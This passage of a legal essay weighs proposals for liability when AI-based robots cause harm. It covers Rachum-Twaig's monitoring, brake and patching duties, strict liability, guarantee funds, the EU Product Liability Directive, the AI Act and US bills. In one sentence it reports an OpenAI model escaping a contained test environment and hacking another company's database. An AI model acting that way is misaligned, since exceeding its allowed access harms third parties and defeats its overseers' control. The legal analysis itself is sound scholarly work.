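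This goes well beyond ordinary strict liability. Both Rachum-Twaig and Erdélyi and Erdélyi point out that a claimant under ordinary strict liability must still show that the harm was of a foreseeable kind. A court that applied that requirement could turn away the victims reformers want strict liability to protect. Vladeck's version would help them, but Erdélyi and Erdélyi find it slightly inconsistent with legal doctrine, and they object more generally to using strict liability to get around problems of fault and foreseeability.

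Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues for strict liability by analogy with employers, who pay for their employees' wrongs even when the employers themselves did nothing wrong. Lior would treat an AI system as a "judgment-proof" agent, one from which a victim can recover nothing, and make the human principal pay in its place. Lior argues that victims can do little to protect themselves, while the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system.

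Rachum-Twaig doubts that anyone controls an unpredictable robot the way an employer controls a worker. Lior can answer that the analogy depends on whom the law can usefully influence, and that a robot need not resemble an employee in every respect. That is a fair answer, but several people may have some claim to be the robot's principal. Employers are also normally liable only for their employees' wrongs, so a court would need a way to decide when a machine has committed one. If it asks whether a reasonable person would have acted as the robot did, it brings back much of the negligence inquiry.

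Another design, called manufacturer residual liability, mixes negligence with strict liability. Operators and victims bear losses caused by their own carelessness, and the manufacturer pays for accidents in which neither was careless. Courts apply the fault test only to operators and victims, whose conduct they can most easily judge. Manufacturers have the incentive Shavell described, because they save money by making robots safer. The rule differs from presumed negligence mainly in who bears the loss when no one is to blame. Rachum-Twaig leaves that loss with the victim, while the residual rule assigns it to the manufacturer, which may be just as ignorant of the risk but can spread the cost over its sales.

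Erdélyi and Erdélyi would instead pay such victims from a guarantee fund, modelled on the schemes that repay customers when a bank fails. It would cover cases where a lawsuit has little or no chance of success because the system's failure or the resulting harm was unforeseeable, or where suing would be too costly or complicated. They suggest that each sector have its own fund, with compulsory membership, and that AI companies pay in advance according to the risk each presents. Victims would file a claim with the fund and give up the right to sue if they accepted an award. Their reference list does not include Rachum-Twaig's article, but Erdélyi and Erdélyi start from much the same view of the problem.

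They share Rachum-Twaig's dislike of no-fault insurance as a replacement for tort law. They write that such schemes encourage carelessness and usually pay only part of the loss. A fund alongside the courts avoids some of his objections, since a country could start one without abolishing lawsuits or persuading other countries to join. If contributions depended on risk, somebody would still have to estimate it, whereas flat contributions would make careful companies subsidise careless ones.

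Less attractively, Erdélyi and Erdélyi would add the social usefulness of AI to the burden side of Hand's formula for negligence. Under the ordinary formula, leaving out a $5,000 safeguard against a $1 million accident is careless if the accident's probability exceeds 0.5%. Crediting the AI with $10,000 of social usefulness would raise that threshold to 1.5%. But if the AI is just as useful with the safeguard, it is hard to see why its usefulness should excuse leaving the safeguard out. The change would also send more victims to the fund.

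### Negligence without the three duties

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because a developer captures only part of the benefit its model brings to society, but under strict liability it would have to pay for all of the harm. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often. A general subsidy would not fix this, because the developer could take the money and still have the model refuse.

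For general-purpose models, this argument is better than Rachum-Twaig's because it holds even if the developer knows the risk exactly. It is less convincing for a home-safety robot, because most of the benefit goes to the household that buys it, and the maker can charge for that benefit.

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. First, if a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could infer from the behaviour alone that the developer had been careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Second, developers would owe a duty of care against some economic and emotional harm where the model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as when an AI sales agent defrauds a customer.

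Rachum-Twaig's presumption depends on what the company failed to do, while Ramakrishnan's inference depends on what the model did. The results differ when a company has met every duty and its robot still behaves appallingly. The claimant then has no presumption under the quasi-safe harbour, but can get to a jury under Ramakrishnan's rule with no other evidence of carelessness. The wider duty of care would also cover some of the financial losses that Rachum-Twaig's proposal leaves unresolved.

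Unlike products liability, negligence does not depend on a sale, which is another advantage. Ramakrishnan mentions an OpenAI model that escaped from a contained testing environment in 2026 and hacked another company's online database. Nobody had sold that company anything. The duties Rachum-Twaig proposes do not require a sale either, so they might apply in such a case.

According to Ramakrishnan, most scholars of AI liability have been hostile to negligence. A note lists some exceptions, among them Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability*, due in 2027. According to the note, they would apply negligence to some harms and products liability, strict liability or no liability to others. The note does not mention Rachum-Twaig, although he builds his proposal on negligence and also wants different rules for different uses of AI.

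### The locked-in resident, again

The home-safety robot that mistakes a family member for a burglar could cause harm even if the maker met all three duties and nobody ignored an alarm. The resident might break an ankle climbing out of a window, and a court might find that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That finding would be generous to the maker, because a robot that controls the locks can obviously lock somebody in. It is more plausible that the monitoring missed the incident, because an anomaly detector may not flag a lockout if the robot routinely locks doors against suspected burglars.

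| Rule | Who bears the cost of the ankle? |
|---|---|
| Presumed negligence | The resident, who cannot prove that anyone was careless |
| Ordinary strict liability | The maker, unless the court requires a foreseeable type of harm, in which case the resident |
| Vladeck's strict liability | Probably the maker, or the robot's own insurance if it has legal personality |
| Employer analogy | The robot's principal, who could be another member of the household |
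| Manufacturer residual liability | The maker, unless the resident was careless in using the window |
| No-fault insurance | The insurer, up to the scheme's limits |
| Guarantee fund | The fund, if the loss is large enough to qualify |

Several of these answers change if the resident lost only a few hours of freedom. No-fault motoring schemes pay for bodily injury, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi report a widespread view that guarantee schemes should ideally cover only substantial losses. The resident might then do best under the employer analogy, because a human guard who did the same thing could be liable for false imprisonment, which does not require physical injury. But if the resident owns the robot, the resident may also be its principal, which would leave nobody to sue.

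The resident with the broken ankle could even do worse under Rachum-Twaig's proposal than under existing law. Few consumers expect a security robot to imprison them, so a products liability claim might succeed in a court that applies the consumer-expectations test, but the quasi-safe harbour would remove that claim.

In a note answering Vladeck, Rachum-Twaig defends leaving some victims uncompensated, arguing that this result follows from either of two theories of tort law. On an economic view, the law should make someone pay only where that is efficient, for instance because that person could have prevented the harm. On a corrective justice view, an injurer owes compensation only if they breached a duty not to cause the harm.

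Existing law does leave many victims of blameless accidents without compensation. If a driver with no history of illness has a sudden heart attack and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian may well recover nothing in negligence. Someone hurt by a robot does not obviously deserve more compensation than someone hurt by a person, especially if robots turn out to be safer. And a maker that has monitored its robot, fitted a brake and issued every patch can reasonably ask what else it should have done.

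But if Rachum-Twaig is right about new types of harm, victims of unforeseeable robot behaviour will be far more common than pedestrians hit by drivers with heart attacks. The economic view also supports him less than he suggests. He acknowledges that one reason for compensation is to make people bear the costs their activities impose on others. If victims of unforeseeable harm bear those costs instead, robots will look cheaper than they are, and companies may sell too many of them.

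In another note, Rachum-Twaig considers the fairness argument that manufacturers should pay for the risk because they profit from it. He answers that users may gain more from a robot than its manufacturer does. That may justify sharing the cost with users, but it doesn't justify leaving all of it to a visitor who gained nothing from the robot and was in the house when it locked the doors.

On balance, Rachum-Twaig has a reasonable case for not calling a maker negligent when it has done everything the rules required, but a weaker one for leaving the victim without compensation. He mostly objects to insurance as a replacement for tort law, and the three duties could operate alongside a guarantee fund. Courts would handle cases in which someone broke a duty or was careless, and the fund would compensate victims in the rest. Its administrators would probably set the first year's contributions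 too high or too low, but they could correct them as claims came in.

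## How close is the proposal to what lawmakers have written?

European Union law now has counterparts to all three of Rachum-Twaig's duties. But an injured person's main remedy is strict liability, which he rejected as a general solution, and a company that meets its safety duties still faces products liability claims. The similarity isn't evidence that lawmakers drew on his article, because monitoring, stop buttons and software updates were already common safety measures.

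### The 2017 robotics resolution

Rachum-Twaig discusses only one EU liability proposal, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). This resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a new law. Parliament saw the problem much as he did. It thought existing rules covered a robot's acts where someone "could have foreseen and avoided" the harmful behaviour, but not where the robot learns from its own experience and behaves unforeseeably.

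Under Parliament's scheme, producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to buy insurance, as motorists do. A compensation fund would pay where there was no insurance, and possibly in other cases. Each robot would have a number in an EU register, so anyone dealing with it could find out which fund covered it, who paid into that fund and how far liability for property damage was limited. Those who paid into the fund might have their liability limited in return.

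That limit on liability looks like an early safe harbour, but a company would get it by paying into a fund, whereas under Rachum-Twaig's proposal a company gets protection by monitoring and patching its robots. Such a payment does not in itself prevent accidents, but it does provide some money for the victim, which his quasi-safe harbour does not.

Rachum-Twaig presents the scheme as five recommended principles. The body of the resolution lists them as options for the Commission to study, although the annex recommends compulsory insurance and a fund more firmly. He leaves out a sixth option, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused. He expected the question of robot personhood to be a decade or more away.

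Parliament did not choose between strict liability and what it called a risk management approach, which would place liability on whoever could minimise the risk. The second approach resembles Rachum-Twaig's rule that the duties fall on those better placed to carry them out. Parliament also suggested that when a supplier stops maintaining an advanced medical device, independent bodies should take over repairs and software updates, using source code that manufacturers would have to hand over. Rachum-Twaig's duty to patch has no such fallback, so it would do little once the designer had gone bankrupt.

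Insurers were uneasy about the resolution. Nicolas Jeanmart of Insurance Europe, the industry's trade body, found the idea of blanket compulsory insurance for robot producers concerning, according to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017). Compulsory cover would have brought insurers new customers, so their concern gives some support to Rachum-Twaig's doubts about insurance.

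### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, one on fault-based claims over AI and one on defective products. According to the law firm Wiggin, the first, the AI Liability Directive, had two main provisions. Claimants could have obtained evidence about high-risk AI systems, and courts would have presumed, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output, unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* says the directive aimed to give people harmed by AI protection comparable to that for people harmed by other technologies.

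This presumption would have applied to a different part of the claim from Rachum-Twaig's. Suppose the designer of a home-safety robot neglects a required patch to its face recognition, and the robot locks in a resident, who is injured. Under Rachum-Twaig's rule, the court presumes that the designer was careless, but the resident may still have to prove that the missing patch caused the lockout. Under the AI Liability Directive, the resident would normally have had to prove the designer's fault, and the court could then have presumed that it caused the lockout. The resident would still have had to show that the lockout caused the injury.

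The two presumptions would have worked well together. A lawmaker could set the duties, treat a breach as carelessness and presume that the breach caused the robot's behaviour. The designer would then have to rebut this, for example by showing that a missing patch affected only the speakers.

The proposal never became law. The European Commission listed it for withdrawal in an annex to its February 2025 work programme because there was "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). The notice appeared on 6 October, which is why the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, *AI liability directive*, gives an October date.

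The official reason was a lack of political agreement, which does not settle whether the presumption was a good idea. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the February announcement followed a Paris summit where the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. According to Wiggin, the adoption of the AI Act and the new product rules had led people to ask whether a further directive was necessary.

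### Strict liability for defective software

The other proposal became law as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to update their national laws, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December. The original text read "after 9 December", and the old 1985 directive covered products marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May. Robots sold earlier generally stay under the 1985 rules, whenever the accident happens.

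Liability under the directive is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must make certain presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
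| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this risk | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but the defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

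The presumption for breaches of safety requirements is the closest to Rachum-Twaig's proposal, because in both, a defendant's breach of a fixed rule spares the claimant a difficult part of the case. It also settles two points he left open: the defendant can rebut the presumption, and it arises only if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

The presumption of causation for typical damage will do little to help the first victim of a new type of harm, because the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, text from shortly before publication) ties that presumption mainly to similar past cases. Such a victim would have to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases instead. The preamble mentions machine learning as a possible source of difficulty, and a claimant need not explain how the AI system works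 to benefit from this presumption.

EU lawmakers justified this help by saying that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person". Rachum-Twaig's case against strict liability depends on doubting that this is true of AI-based robots. Both views could be correct, because a manufacturer may be unable to predict what its robot will do and still know far more than a customer about its training, test results and earlier complaints. A claimant needs that information in court.

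The directive also has an indirect version of his patching duty. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It cannot do so if the defect came from the lack of a safety update and the product was still within its control, which includes being able to supply updates. This is harsher than Rachum-Twaig's proposal, because a company that worked hard on a patch but still failed to make its robot safe cannot use that effort as a defense.

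Rachum-Twaig also does not say how long a designer must keep supporting a robot. Under the directive, the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after twenty-five years for injuries that take a long time to appear. The ten years could start again if continued learning substantially changes the robot, because under the preamble the modified robot counts as reaching the market at the time of the change.

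### Services, new harms and foreseeability

Rachum-Twaig complained that products liability often fails to reach AI that companies supply as a service. The European Union has largely dealt with this by defining software as a product. According to the preamble, this applies whether the software is on a device, in the cloud or available by subscription, so his online robot DJ would count as a product. A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, can count as a component of that product.

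His robot masseuse is a harder case. An injured client could sue the robot's manufacturer, but a spa that only bought and used the robot is not a manufacturer, and the directive does not cover services as such. To sue the spa, the client would need another legal basis, such as contract or negligence. The directive also excludes non-commercial open-source software, although a company that builds such software into a product it sells may be liable for the software's defects.

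The directive handles foreign manufacturers better than his remarks on borders might suggest. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the victim may be able to sue the company that stored and dispatched the product. A European injured by an American manufacturer's product therefore does not need a worldwide scheme to seek compensation, but the directive does not help someone injured in Japan.

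His complaint about new types of harm mostly stands. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. According to the preamble, financial loss on its own, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability. The manufacturer of an AI personal assistant could therefore be liable under the directive if the assistant wiped its owner's only copies of family photographs, but not if it sent the owner's medical records to a stranger. In the second case, the owner might still have a claim under data protection law.

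The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive therefore matters most to people whose harm is not physical. A jobseeker unfairly rejected by an AI system, or a customer who lost money because of one, may still have a claim under national law. But if that claim depends on fault, the claimant will not have the help with evidence and causation that the Commission proposed.

On foreseeability, EU lawmakers took nearly the opposite view to Rachum-Twaig's. He argued that unexpected behaviour is part of what the customer buys, so it is hard to call it a defect. Under the EU rules, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to go on learning. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by listing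 every conceivable side effect in the instructions. Rachum-Twaig worried that consumers who know AI is unpredictable might be taken to have accepted the danger. The EU test answers this worry because it is based on what the public is *entitled* to expect.

A manufacturer can still rely on unforeseeability through the development risk defence. It is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time is when the product reached the market or the period in which it remained within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer cannot use the defence merely because it had not looked for the defect.

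It is unclear how the defence applies to learning robots. The manufacturer would argue that nobody could have discovered this particular behaviour in advance. The victim would reply that the defect was the robot's capacity to develop dangerous behaviour, which everyone knew about. The result again depends on how specifically the court describes what went wrong. The victim seems to have the better argument, because the manufacturer's reading would extend the defence to many of the cases in which the manufacturer should pay according to the preamble. However, courts can use a preamble only to interpret a directive's articles, not to override them.

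Member states can also limit the defence. They may keep existing national rules that exclude it if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and they may introduce new exclusions for particular categories of product if these are proportionate and in the public interest. A country could therefore make manufacturers of household robots liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered.

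The resident who broke an ankle climbing out of a window would probably do better under these rules than under Rachum-Twaig's. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a security robot that locks in the people it is meant to protect seems comparable. A court could then presume a defect even if the maker had met all three duties. The maker might argue that a broken ankle is not typical of a faulty lock, that the defect was undiscoverable, or that the resident was careless in using the window. If those arguments failed, it would have to pay. A resident who lost only a few hours of freedom would get nothing under the directive unless the experience caused recognised psychological harm.

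### Stop buttons, monitoring and the missing safe harbour

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on the safety of AI systems, contains the nearest equivalents of the emergency brake and the monitoring duty. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. The safe-state requirement improves on a bare duty to fit a brake, since stopping a surgical robot halfway through a cut could be worse than letting it finish.

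Providers must also collect and analyse information about how their systems perform in use, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Rachum-Twaig's monitoring duty also includes warning potential victims, such as a family already living with a robot. A report to a regulator may make later robots safer without warning that family. Under the Act, these duties were originally to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

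The duties also apply to different systems. Rachum-Twaig's depend on how unpredictable a robot is, while the AI Act's depend largely on what a system is used for. A fairly predictable program that sorts job applications can be high-risk under the Act, while a much less predictable chatbot that recommends films may not be. The Act's approach is easier to administer because a company usually knows what its product is for but may not know how unpredictable it will become.

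Breaking the AI Act does not by itself give a victim a right to compensation, but it can help the victim win a claim under the Product Liability Directive. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record their operation automatically, and the directive's preamble says that a court should presume a product defective if it lacks legally required means of recording its operation. Together, the two laws come close to the structure of Rachum-Twaig's proposal, because the AI Act sets a duty and the directive makes it easier for a victim to claim when a company breaches it.

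The directive has no equivalent of Rachum-Twaig's quasi-safe harbour, which rewards compliance. A manufacturer that meets every safety requirement avoids one presumption of defect, but the victim can still prove a defect or rely on another presumption. A narrow exemption applies where obeying the law caused the defect, for instance if a compulsory brake made the robot fall on someone. Member states could not add the quasi-safe harbour themselves for the types of damage that the directive covers, because the directive forbids national laws that limit or exclude liability under it.

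The German legal scholar Philipp Hacker thought the Commission's original package offered victims too little. In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), he called it half-hearted because it relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He also argued that the contrast between a fault-based directive and a supposedly strict one was largely fictional. He proposed replacing both with a single regulation.

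Hacker wanted truly strict liability for high-risk systems that should not cause any harm, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. For systems that inevitably disadvantage some people, such as credit scoring, he preferred rebuttable presumptions. This distinction is a better basis than unpredictability for deciding who should pay. A bank's software has to turn some applicants down, and the difficult question is whether it did so wrongly. A home-safety robot should not injure the people who live there, whether or not its designer could have foreseen how.

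### Two American proposals

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal products liability claim against their developers. This would address Rachum-Twaig's complaint about services, but it would extend products liability where his quasi-safe harbour would remove it.

The American policy writer Dean Ball proposed something nearer to a safe harbour in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers of the most advanced AI models could voluntarily seek certification from private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Ball's plan provides an institution to write the standards and check compliance, which Rachum-Twaig's article lacks.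 Its weakness is that certifiers who depend on developers for business may compete by being lenient, so the plan depends heavily on how well the government supervises them.

The protections also differ in when they apply and which claims they block. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, Ball's protection could block the victim's tort claim against the developer. Under Rachum-Twaig's proposal, the victim could still try to prove negligence, perhaps by showing that the developer's own monitoring had detected the fraud and nobody acted. If the model emptied the account without anyone misusing it, Ball's protection for misuse would not apply. Rachum-Twaig's quasi-safe harbour would apply, but it would remove only a products liability claim, which the victim probably would not have had anyway because the loss was purely financial.
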